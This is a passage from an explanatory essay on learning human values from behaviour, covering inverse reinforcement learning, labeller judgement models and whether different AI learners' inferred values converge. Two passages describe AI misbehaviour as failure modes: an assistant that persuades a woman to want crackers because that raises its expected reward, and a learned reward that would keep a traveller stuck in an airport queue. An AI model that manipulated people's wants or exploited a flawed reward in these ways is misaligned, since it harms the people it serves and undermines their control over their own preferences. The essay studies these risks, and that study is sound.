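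Even a learner that knows what kind of planner she is, and exactly how she discounts, can fail if it then plans with a different discount. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly all environments in which every course of events ends. Whatever her true reward is, some other reward predicts the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the two discounts are equal at the first step. With the gym's discounting, γ must be exactly 0.5. Even then, the same problem arises in some environments, because the discounts differ at later steps. This matters because much of the reason for wanting an assistant is that it should be more consistent than the person it helps. The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so watching her in others might help, but the proof by Cao and colleagues doesn't cover hyperbolic discounters.

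### Are ordinary records varied enough?

Amin and Singh, and Rolland and colleagues, tested their methods on simulated agents in artificial environments, so their experiments don't show how much variety there is in a real person's records. One person's record comes from roughly one set of wants, but it probably has too little variety because most of her days are alike. The records of a million people cover many more situations, but those people want different things. A developer who pools their records gains variety but can no longer assume that all the behaviour comes from one set of wants, which is the assumption that makes variety useful.

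People also choose many of their own situations. A woman who hates driving on motorways may take a job near her home, and a record of her commute will then contain no motorway driving. The learner could infer how she feels about motorways from her choice of job, but only if it knew which other jobs she could have had.

Some actions are too rare for a learner to measure their probabilities. A noisily rational person takes every action some of the time, and the theorems assume that the learner knows how often. With β = 1, an action worth 14 units less than the alternative has a probability of about one in a million. A record of ordinary length will contain no instance of it, and the learner can't use that record to distinguish an option she mildly dislikes from one she finds unthinkable if she has rarely faced either.

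Everyday life provides some useful changes, such as a new toll or a bus strike, and can even provide something like a change in patience. Suppose a tenant learns that her lease has a 20% chance of ending each month. Any benefit that depends on living there next month should then count for 0.8 times as much to her as before. A learner could compare her behaviour before and after the news, if it knew that she had heard and believed it. Rolland and colleagues suggest that economics and finance are promising fields because the environment there keeps changing.

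Observing more people, and observing them in more situations, probably reveals a good deal about common trade-offs, such as how much money people will spend to save time. It reveals much less about their preferences about things they have never been able to influence, which are often the things a more capable assistant could change for them. For example, if someone has never been able to choose the climate she lives in, an assistant can't learn from her past behaviour whether to move her somewhere dry.

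## Learning from questions, corrections and interaction between people

Asking questions lets a learner get information about situations people haven't yet faced. For example, an assistant can ask someone whether she would like to live somewhere dry. She can also correct the assistant, and if she knows that it is learning from her, she can act in ways that make what she wants clearer. To use this information, the learner has to make assumptions about how people answer, correct and teach that it can't get from the answers, corrections and lessons alone.

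### When the person is trying to teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as she would if no machine were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan dropped this assumption in 2016, when they proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. Her best strategy may therefore include actions that earn less reward now but teach the machine something useful for later.

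Suppose a woman is about to let an assistant plan her next 50 walks home. Today she goes through the park, which takes ten minutes longer than the direct route. She knows that the assistant's map shows shortcuts that would make the park only two minutes longer, and that it will use them if it learns that she likes the park. If a walk through the park is worth v minutes to her, today's walk and the next 50 are together worth

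(v − 10) + 50·(v − 2) = 51v − 110,

which is positive whenever v is above about 2.2. A learner that thinks she is simply walking home will conclude that the park is worth at least ten minutes to her. A learner that thinks she is teaching will conclude only that it is worth at least 2.2. If the shortcuts later close and the park takes five minutes longer, the first learner will still send her through it, while the second may not.

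People seem to change their behaviour when they know that a machine is learning from it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators, the people who label data for AI systems, often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm. A reward model trained on such answers would learn what the annotators think a machine ought to do, which may differ from what they like.

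### Many kinds of evidence as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 that a learner could interpret almost any human feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. They call this *reward-rational choice*. If φ(c) is the course of events that a choice c stands for, the probability of that choice is

P(c) = exp(β·R(φ(c))) / Σ exp(β·R(φ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ that she could have chosen. Different kinds of feedback differ in the set of options and in what each option stands for:

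| What she does | What else she could have done | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Walks along the canal | Taken any other route | The canal route |
| Says she prefers the canal to the main road | Said she prefers the main road | The route she names |
| Drags the assistant's planned route onto the canal path | Left it alone or dragged it elsewhere | The corrected route |
| Switches the assistant off | Let it carry on | Everything up to that moment, with nothing further from the assistant |

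The formula lets a learner combine all this evidence about one reward function, but someone has to specify the options she was choosing between. Suppose the assistant plans a route along the main road every morning. She drags the route to the canal on 90% of mornings, leaves it unchanged on the rest, and never drags it to the park. With β = 1, a learner that assumes she was choosing only between the canal and the main road infers that the canal is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more to her than the main road, and infers nothing about the park. A learner that includes the park among her options infers that she likes it much less than the main road. That inference is wrong if she doesn't know there is a path through the park.

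She may also be more reliable in some kinds of feedback than in others, or have different biases. In the canteen, where she takes the cake 73% of the time, her preference for cake over salad, d, and the pull of temptation, b, satisfy β·d + b = 1. Suppose the learner also asks her many times which lunch she would rather have, and she answers "cake" only 27% of the time. This gives a second equation,

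β′·d + b′ = −1,

where β′ is her reliability when she answers questions and b′ is any pull on her answers, such as a wish to sound healthy. The learner has gained one equation and two unknowns. With β = β′ = 1, a learner that trusts what she says sets b′ to 0 and concludes that she prefers salad (d = −1) and gives in to temptation (b = 2). A learner that trusts what she does sets b to 0 and concludes that she prefers cake (d = 1) and gives the answers she thinks she should (b′ = −2).

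If both reliabilities are positive, the question still shows that at least one pull isn't zero, so she can't simply be a noisy chooser who is equally honest in both settings. But the learner can't work out from this which lunch to order.

### Answers from people who may not have noticed

Reliability can also vary from one question to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of each answer as

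ℓ = η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see if she considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β depends on how easily she can detect that difference in this question, and the default η covers effects such as favouring the first option. The equation simplifies an economic theory called *rational inattention*, in which every bit of information people take in before choosing requires effort. The more effort each bit requires, the lower β is.

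In this model, answers can split evenly because two replies are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few people notice. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss treats both cases as a tie. Xing considers this dangerous because the hardest differences to notice may include those that matter most for safety, such as a hidden risk in a plan that looks helpful.

More answers of the same kind can't separate rewards, attention and defaults, because for any rewards and any levels of attention, the defaults η = ℓ − β·Δ reproduce the answers exactly. If the learner assumes that there are no defaults, the majority answer to each question shows which option is better, because β can't be negative. But the size of the difference in reward remains unknown, since a large difference with little attention produces the same answers as a small difference with a lot of attention.

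A Bradley-Terry model can then rank replies wrongly even if a majority answers each question correctly. In Xing's example, replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is accurate but untidy, B is tidy but inaccurate, and C is neither. People notice tidiness at a glance but have to work to check accuracy. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks the tidy, inaccurate reply first.

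No set of scores fits these answers exactly. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. Xing looked for mismatches of this kind in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where all mismatches came from chance. The excess was statistically significant, but it weakened or disappeared when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also have come from pooling different voters and prompts, so it is only weak evidence about attention.

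Inattention also makes answers less informative. When the signal is weak, the number of answers needed to establish which of two options is better is proportional to 1/β², where β measures attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many answers. Xing therefore recommends collecting other measurements alongside the answers and helping people notice the relevant differences. Researchers on *scalable oversight* try to do the latter by giving human judges assistance.

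How long people take to answer can give some information about how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Tavares and colleagues also recorded where people looked. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose.

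This shows that response times contain information that choices lack. It doesn't show that they can distinguish a question whose options are almost equally good from one whose options differ in a way the person can't see, because only the limits of people's eyesight hid anything relevant in this task. Someone who never notices a mistake in a chatbot's reply may answer quickly, or may hesitate because the replies look equally good, so the learner would also need a model of response times.

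### What a labeller is judging

When people compare short clips of behaviour instead of single replies, what they think they are comparing also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe three possibilities. In the table, V*(s) is the value of situation s if everything goes as well as possible from then on, and Q*(s, a) is that value if action a is taken first.

| What the labeller judges | Score of a clip |
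|---|---|
| Past reward (*partial return*) | The sum of the rewards in the clip |
| Quality of the decisions (*regret*) | Minus the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps |
| Past reward and future prospects (*change in expected return*) | The sum of the rewards, plus V* at the end, minus V* at the start |

The dental patient in an earlier example valued a visit at −3.7 and the later benefit at 7.4. Suppose a labeller with these values compares a clip of a visit, which ends before the benefit arrives, with a clip of an afternoon at home worth 0. If she judges only past reward, she chooses the visit about 2% of the time. If she also considers what will follow, with γ = 0.9, the visit is worth −3.7 + 0.9 × 7.4 ≈ 3, and she chooses it 95% of the time. A learner that saw this second set of choices and wrongly assumed she was judging only past reward would infer that she enjoys dental visits.

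The last two rows of the table give the same preferences between clips when nothing depends on chance, but they can give different ones when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 units and has a 1% chance of winning 100. In one clip someone buys a ticket and wins, and in another she doesn't buy one. A labeller who judges the outcome prefers the first clip, while one who judges the decision prefers the second, because the ticket loses 1 unit on average.

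*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses what happens when people judge future prospects but the learner assumes that they judge only past reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same situation, and the comparisons link all the situations together. With unlimited data, the learner then infers a reward function equal to V*, the optimal value of being in each situation, plus a constant. It therefore treats the value of being in a situation as the reward received there.

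This error is worse than potential shaping because the mistaken reward adds the value of a promising situation without subtracting anything to cancel it. A system can therefore collect that value repeatedly by staying in the situation.

Marklund and colleagues give an abstract example with three situations, which can be pictured as ordinary days, an airport queue and a holiday. Suppose these are worth 0, −1 and 100 a day. Each ordinary day brings a 1% chance of leave, which consists of a day in the queue and then a day's holiday, after which ordinary days resume. Taking every holiday gives an average of (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 a day. With ordinary days set to 0, the learned reward is about 97 for the queue and 99 for the holiday. An assistant that maximises the learned reward would keep the traveller in the queue for ever, because staying there gives a learned reward of 97 a day, while taking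 the holidays gives about 1.9. Even if every other reward were correct, a reward of 5 for the queue would be enough to keep her there.

The example only works if the unpleasant situation can go on indefinitely and the good one can't. Marklund and colleagues note that longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value, and that their exact definition of this mixture is probably too strict for real systems. The problem doesn't arise in this form for most chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, training usually treats each reply as a single decision, which makes the three kinds of judgement almost equivalent. The differences would matter more for systems that carry out long tasks.

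### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements fit the existing model instead of looking for a better one. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses points for each move, collects coins and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because participants had learned the game's reward function, the researchers could check which kind of judgement best predicted their answers.

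In the first experiment, each group of about 40 people saw paths labelled with their past reward, their regret, or neither. Showing either quantity moved people's answers towards the corresponding model. This isn't a practical method, because a developer who could display these numbers would already know the reward function. In the second experiment, ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, and their answers again moved towards the corresponding model. When other participants learned the method in this game and then applied it in a different one, training in past reward still worked, but training in regret had no clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people were also already closer to the regret model, so training had less room to move their answers towards it.

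The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made answers fit past reward significantly better than asking "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers slightly towards regret, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to bring out judgements of future prospects, but the only significant effect was that answers fitted regret better.

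The learned reward usually improved when people's answers agreed more closely with a model. However, people trained in past reward followed that model more closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse play than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from past-reward judgements.

The groups were small and the game was simple, but the experiments suggest that a developer can partly choose the rationality model by choosing the instructions people are given. Two developers who use the same model and give the same instructions would have one less reason to disagree. However, they could check whether people were following the instructions only in tasks where they already knew the reward. Training people also doesn't help with records of ordinary behaviour, such as the lunch choices of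 the woman in the canteen, because the people in those records weren't trained.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried a two-stage method for cases where the rewards are known for some tasks. The learner first trains a neural network on those tasks to predict a person's actions from the rewards. It then freezes this learned planner and adjusts the rewards for the other tasks until the planner's predictions match the person's actions.

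In the canteen example, suppose the woman sometimes orders for herself on days when the learner knows from another source that salad is worth 1 unit more to her than cake. If she still takes the cake 73% of the time, then with β = 1 the effect of temptation, b, must satisfy −1 + b = 1, so b is 2. If she also takes the cake 73% of the time on ordinary days, when her wants are unknown, the learner can conclude that d = 1 − 2 = −1, so she prefers salad. If she had taken the cake only 27% of the time on the known days, b would be 0, and taking it 73% of the time on ordinary days would mean that she prefers cake.

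The calculation works only if temptation is equally strong on both kinds of day. It also needs known tasks that separate preference from temptation. Paying her different amounts to take the salad would reveal β, from how quickly her choices change with the payment, but each payment would only change the total β·d + b by a known amount, without showing how much of the total comes from preference and how much from temptation. Someone also has to specify what she wants in the known tasks, which requires a normative assumption unless the learner can find this out without interpreting her behaviour.

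Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the network starts as a noisily rational planner and then adapts to fit someone who is systematically irrational. Many combinations of planner and reward fit equally well, and training tends to find one near the starting point. That should help with people who are mostly sensible, but the network could mistake a woman who is strongly and constantly tempted by cake for someone who loves it. Both versions had mixed results.

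### Praise, blame and regret

People often tell each other what they regard as a mistake. If a man arrives late, says that his train was cancelled, and his friend stops being annoyed, a learner can infer that both of them think he wanted to be on time and couldn't have helped being late. His lateness alone doesn't show this. Praise can show which results people count as successes, and an excuse such as "I thought the shop was open" lets a learner separate what someone wanted from what she believed.

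In the blog post *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes using such remarks as normative assumptions. He first assumes that feelings and expressions of regret contain true information about what a person wants. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. He says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the phone. If we treat these remarks as mere sounds, he could want either gift, but assuming they are true lets us conclude that he wants the sword.

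Assuming that his remarks are true doesn't settle how rational he is. Perhaps he wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, but is so bad at getting what he wants that he tells the truth. Watching him try to get a gift would help, because if he works to get the sword and is then glad to have it, his actions and remarks agree. A learner could still suppose that he is rational about gifts and irrational about speech, but that account needs two planners instead of one. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against it once someone has assumed that the remarks are true, though simplicity doesn't help against reversed accounts on its own.

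Armstrong then points out a weakness in this approach, which is that the learner needs to know when people mean what they say. For example, someone who receives a phone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say he likes it whether he does or not. If the rule for telling when people are sincere is complicated, simplicity helps much less, because the learner again has to separate complex errors from complex wants. A reader of the post adds that if a person regretted every choice he made, his regret would reveal nothing about his preferences.

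If a system asks people which of their remarks are sincere, their answers may be insincere too. In a sequel from November 2017, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong considers training a system on a database of labelled lies, but objects that the labels are also human judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Scopelliti and colleagues showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, so their accounts of their own mistakes may be too generous.

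The sequel also examines why people call some behaviour a bias. Almost everyone calls anchoring a bias, because an irrelevant number raises the buyer's offer. If the seller either compliments or insults the buyer, and the buyer offers more after a compliment, Armstrong places the behaviour somewhere between a bias and a rational choice. If the whole exchange is broadcast to the world, he considers it perfectly rational to pay less to someone who has insulted you. The pattern of behaviour is the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether the influence on the buyer seems to be something people care about.

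He therefore suggests that people first identify the main emotions and stories about themselves that they consider important, and train a system to recognise them. The system should only then learn from many human judgements and ask its own questions, using these categories to interpret the answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the research agenda he developed from these ideas leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people build in the right assumptions.

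Learning from people's remarks about mistakes seems more promising than learning from behaviour alone, because the remarks at least address which actions were mistakes, a question that behaviour leaves open. But Armstrong accepts that people's values and stories are inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. If one learner takes its categories from people who consider loyalty to family a central value, and another from people who consider it a bias in hiring, they could read the same argument between colleagues and disagree about who made the mistake.

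### People responding to each other

When people deal with each other, what they do also depends on what they expect from others. Suppose a woman lets a colleague have the last slice of cake. Giving it up costs her 1 unit, he enjoys it by 2, and a favour in return would be worth 3 to her. If a is the weight she gives to his enjoyment and q is the chance she sees of a favour, she gives him the cake when

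2a + 3q > 1.

A kind woman who expects nothing in return (a = 0.6, q = 0) and a calculating woman who doesn't care about him (a = 0, q = 0.4) both value giving it up at 1.2, so they behave identically. An assistant that could make an anonymous donation for one of them would need to know which woman she is.

The learner could wait for the colleague's last day at work, when he can no longer return a favour. If she still gives him the cake, a must be above 0.5, provided that she knows he is leaving and doesn't care what anyone else in the room thinks of her. The learner could also observe how often the colleague returns favours, but q is her estimate, and the learner would have to assume that it is accurate. Her estimate may depend on whether she thinks he sees her as generous or as someone who expects favours back. Each level of this reasoning adds beliefs that nobody can observe directly.

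### Learners that shape their own data

The examples so far assume that two learners receive the same record. Learners that choose their own questions may not, even if they are talking to the same people. If their model of people is right, this affects mainly how fast they learn. If it is wrong, it can affect what they learn. In Xing's example with the three replies, a Bradley-Terry learner would reach these scores after unlimited answers, with C fixed at 0:

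| Pairs the learner asks about | A (accurate, untidy) | B (tidy, inaccurate) | C (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; B and C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A and C; B and C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A and B; A and C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |

The people and their answers to each question are the same in every row, but two learners rank A first and two rank B first. A learner that asks about only two of the pairs would also detect no problem, because some set of scores always fits the answers about two pairs perfectly.

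A learner that tries to pick informative questions may use most of them on comparisons that reveal very little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative questions are those whose answers split almost evenly, but people's answers also split evenly when they can't see the difference between the options. The order of the questions can also matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

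A learner that acts can also change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the learner thinks that manipulated behaviour probably doesn't reflect what someone wants. Suppose a woman's lunches are worth 1 a day to her, and an assistant could persuade her to eat crackers, which are worth 0.95. The assistant gives a probability of only 1% to the idea that her new enthusiasm for crackers would be what she really wants, but in that case each lunch would be worth 10. Its expected reward from persuading her is

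0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 1.04,

which is more than 1, so it persuades her. The assistant can choose which new want to create, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

Much milder influence than this can still give two learners different records. Suppose each of the two canteen learners runs the canteen for a month. The one that thinks the woman prefers cake puts it next to the till, and she takes it 88% of the time. The one that thinks she prefers salad moves the cake out of sight, and she takes it 27% of the time. If they ignore their own influence, each will find its opinion confirmed. If they compare records, they will find that the position of the cake changes her log-odds of taking it by 3, but they can still disagree about her preference. One may think that temptation disappears when the cake is out of sight, so the month of salads shows what she wants. The other may think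 that she likes cake and forgot the canteen had any.

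## What could make different learners agree

The two canteen learners reached opposite conclusions from the same lunches because they started from different priors. With the same prior, they would have given the same estimate, however many other rewards fitted the record. So a large set of compatible rewards leads to divergence only if learners choose from it differently, and there are reasons to expect them to choose similarly. A few companies build most of the widely used language models and train them on much of the same public text, and nearly all of these models use the same basic network design, the transformer.

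### Values that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They estimated how much each model valued each outcome, and found that the better two models did on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the more alike their values were. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text is the cause.

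Noise could explain part of the trend. The same study found that weaker models give less consistent answers, which lowers the measured correlation between models. If the values of two models correlate at 0.8, but half of the variation in each set of estimates is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. Measured similarity would then rise with capability even if the underlying values were no closer. The study also asked models what they preferred, which is a different task from using a person's behaviour to infer what she wants.

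Each model may not have one set of values to compare, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and four topics. The estimated values predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back, but they did not carry over reliably into behaviour. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements in several ways and found that the answers did not fit a single set of values. Changing the type of question sometimes reversed which of two offers a model preferred. Two models could therefore agree when asked one type of question and disagree when asked another.

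Pairs of models gave the same answer to questions in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) 74% of the time, with 77% agreement between models from the same developer and 72% between models from different developers. Two models would agree about as often if each had an 85% chance of giving the more common answer, independently on every question. The 74% could therefore come from a shared leaning towards that answer, without much agreement about individual cases.

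*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, models from the same company tended to favour the same values. The companies share public text as training data, so part of the difference must come from something each company does itself. The gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma likewise shows that overlapping text doesn't make base models interchangeable.

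### The "hivemind" and its critics

Different language models also write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used a program to convert each response into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists were. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. They warn that combining several models may add little real diversity if those models share training and priors.

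Jiang and colleagues compared the 71% figure with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one question will share a topic and a vocabulary. They looked at pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold that the original study emphasised.

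Some of the effect remains after this correction, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The models also repeat themselves. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people do so today. The models may have narrowed to one idea, or they may have learned what people usually say.

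### Similar representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. In the earlier example with honesty and politeness, two learners that fitted the same data scored a polite lie differently because they represented politeness on different scales. If networks came to represent the world in the same way, this source of divergence would disappear. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on images and another on text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

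Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared 204 pairs of networks, each made up of a vision model given the images and a language model given the captions. One kind of measure compares how the two networks arrange the whole set of items. Another takes each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates the percentage they share, which would be about 1% by chance.

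Large networks score higher on measures of the whole arrangement even when they have nothing in common, because they have more numbers per input and more layers from which a researcher can pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated this chance level by shuffling the captions, then corrected for it. The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of this kind and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

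Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question. They also prove that, for a simple kind of learner, two different training objectives can produce distances that differ in size but have the same order.

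Value learning depends on how far apart a learner represents different replies, not only on which replies it represents as closest. Suppose one learner represents politeness on a scale 1.1 times that of honesty, and another on a scale twice that of honesty. Both put the four possible replies (honest or not, polite or not) in the same order of closeness. With the smallest-weights rule, the first gives honesty 0.45 of the total weight and politeness 0.55, while the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the choice is between a polite lie and an honest reply that is only a third as polite, the first learner scores the lie at 0.55 and the honest reply at 0.63, so it would recommend the honest reply. The second scores them at 0.8 and 0.47, so it would recommend the lie.

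Some of the similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, with random weights, had more similar representations than trained ones. A shared architecture is also an inductive bias, so this similarity is still a reason to expect agreement, but it isn't evidence that the networks have learned the same facts. In trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the later steps that turn it into an answer, which are the steps that produce a reward model's score.

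### Learning to see similarity as people do

Agreement between learners would be more useful if they also agreed with people. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that a learner learns human values faster and more safely if it judges similarity as people do. They model a learner that estimates the value of a new action from its similarity to actions that people have already rated.

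Suppose people rate stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper at 10 on a moral scale from 0 to 100, which is 40 below the midpoint. In the simplest version of the model, the learner multiplies this −40 by the similarity between the rated action and the new one. A learner that gives theft and refusing to pay a taxi driver a similarity of 0.9 predicts a rating of 14 for the refusal, 36 below the midpoint. A learner that received the same feedback but gives them a similarity of 0.2 predicts a rating of 42, only 8 below the midpoint, and so rates the refusal as a minor wrong.

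Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were to each other and another 200 to rate them on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. They also obtained similarity judgements from 20 language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program. The program trained on 25 of the actions, with the human ratings as rewards, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

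Programs with more human-like similarity judgements did better on the unseen actions for nine of the ten qualities. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.23 for enjoyability. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who is doing it.

The similarity judgements themselves seem to affect performance, not just the general ability of the language model making them. When Wynn and colleagues gradually blended human judgements into each model's own, every model performed better. In a control experiment, they replaced the similarity judgements with the difference in length between the descriptions. The program using length took 438 immoral actions in 1,000 steps on the unseen set, compared with about 18 for a program using human similarity judgements.

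The results rest on 50 actions and on average ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Present models may also resemble people too little for that resemblance to make the models agree with each other. GPT-4 was the most human-like of the 20 models, yet its correlation with the human similarity judgements was only 0.40. Two learners that each reach 0.40 need not agree with each other at all. If each reached 0.9, the correlation between them would be at least 0.62.

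Human-like representations also do not solve the problem of temptation. Someone who sees cake and salad exactly as the woman in the canteen does can still wonder whether she wants the cake. The program did not have to settle this kind of question, because it received ratings and treated them as the values it had to learn.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Learners with the same bias make the same mistakes. Researchers can check this on factual questions by using an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and found that when any two both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 of its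 models got wrong, including one on which all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine.

Agreement between learners is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose a woman seems equally likely to prefer cake or salad, and ten learners, each with an 80% chance of being right, all say cake. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If they share every error, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as with one learner. We can't measure which case applies because we can't check the learners' answers against what she really wants. Shared errors are also why all the reward models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer.

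*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if networks converge, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, they may be converging only on a shared statistical model of their data, not necessarily on one underlying reality. Text contains a lot about what people say they want and how they justify it, which may differ from what they want. Learners that agreed perfectly about the text could therefore all be wrong about what people want in the same way.

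Agreement on common cases is also weak evidence of agreement on rare ones. If two learners agree on 3,000 cases drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one case in a thousand. In a service that makes a million decisions a day, they could still disagree on up to a thousand of them. The estimate also assumes that cases are drawn at random, whereas an optimiser searches for the unusual outputs that score highest.

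Reward models also match human ratings less well where people's preferences differ, as Jiang and colleagues found by collecting 25 human judgements on each of many responses. The measured level of agreement between models can itself depend on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the trolley problem, a choice about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, to four OpenAI models. They seemed to differ with the original wording, but all four converged on the utilitarian answer when a new wording removed some distractions.

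### Designing learners to agree

Developers could also bring about agreement deliberately, most directly by giving every learner the same normative assumptions, such as a fixed limit on how strongly temptation can affect a choice. This would settle the dispute in the canteen, but any mistake in the assumptions would affect every learner, and no disagreement between learners would reveal it. People would also have to agree on the assumptions and state them clearly. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found contradictions and ambiguities in the documents that developers already write to describe how their models should behave.

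Mazeika and colleagues tried taking values from a simulated citizens' assembly. They based the citizens' profiles on US census data and trained a language model to match the group's preferences. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new questions. Real assemblies would be slower and more expensive. If each developer simulated the citizens with its own language model, the differences between base models could reappear in the assembly's preferences.

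A common rule for choosing among compatible rewards requires less agreement about people, but it has to refer to something the learners share. "Use the smallest weights" doesn't, because the reward it selects depends on each learner's scales. The rule could instead select the reward with the smallest sum of squared *scores* on a fixed list of replies. If the list contains the rude, honest reply and the polite lie, every learner in the example of honesty and politeness will score each of them 0.5. Someone has to write the list, though, and learners may still diverge on anything it doesn't constrain. Agreement also doesn't make the result more likely to be true. A rule that splits the credit equally between honesty and politeness is wrong about anyone who cares only about honesty.

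Learners could exchange the whole set of rewards compatible with their data, instead of a single estimate. If one learner's data show that the strength of a woman's preference for cake is between 0 and 2 units, and another's show that it is between 1 and 3, together they can conclude that it is between 1 and 2. They could not work out this range if they exchanged only their single estimates of 1 and 2.

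That works when the learners share a rationality model and differ only in their data. Suppose instead that they have the same canteen record but use the two limits on temptation considered earlier, which gave ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 and −1 to 3 for her preference. If they keep only the values that both limits allow, they adopt the stricter limit. If they keep every value that either allows, neither learner knows which lunch she prefers. The method is also harder to use with large neural networks. In a small, known environment, a learner can describe its whole set of rewards with a formula such as potential shaping, but nobody can write down all the rewards that a large network might have learned from its data, and a handful of trained copies is only a small sample of them.

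### Acting only where every reward concurs

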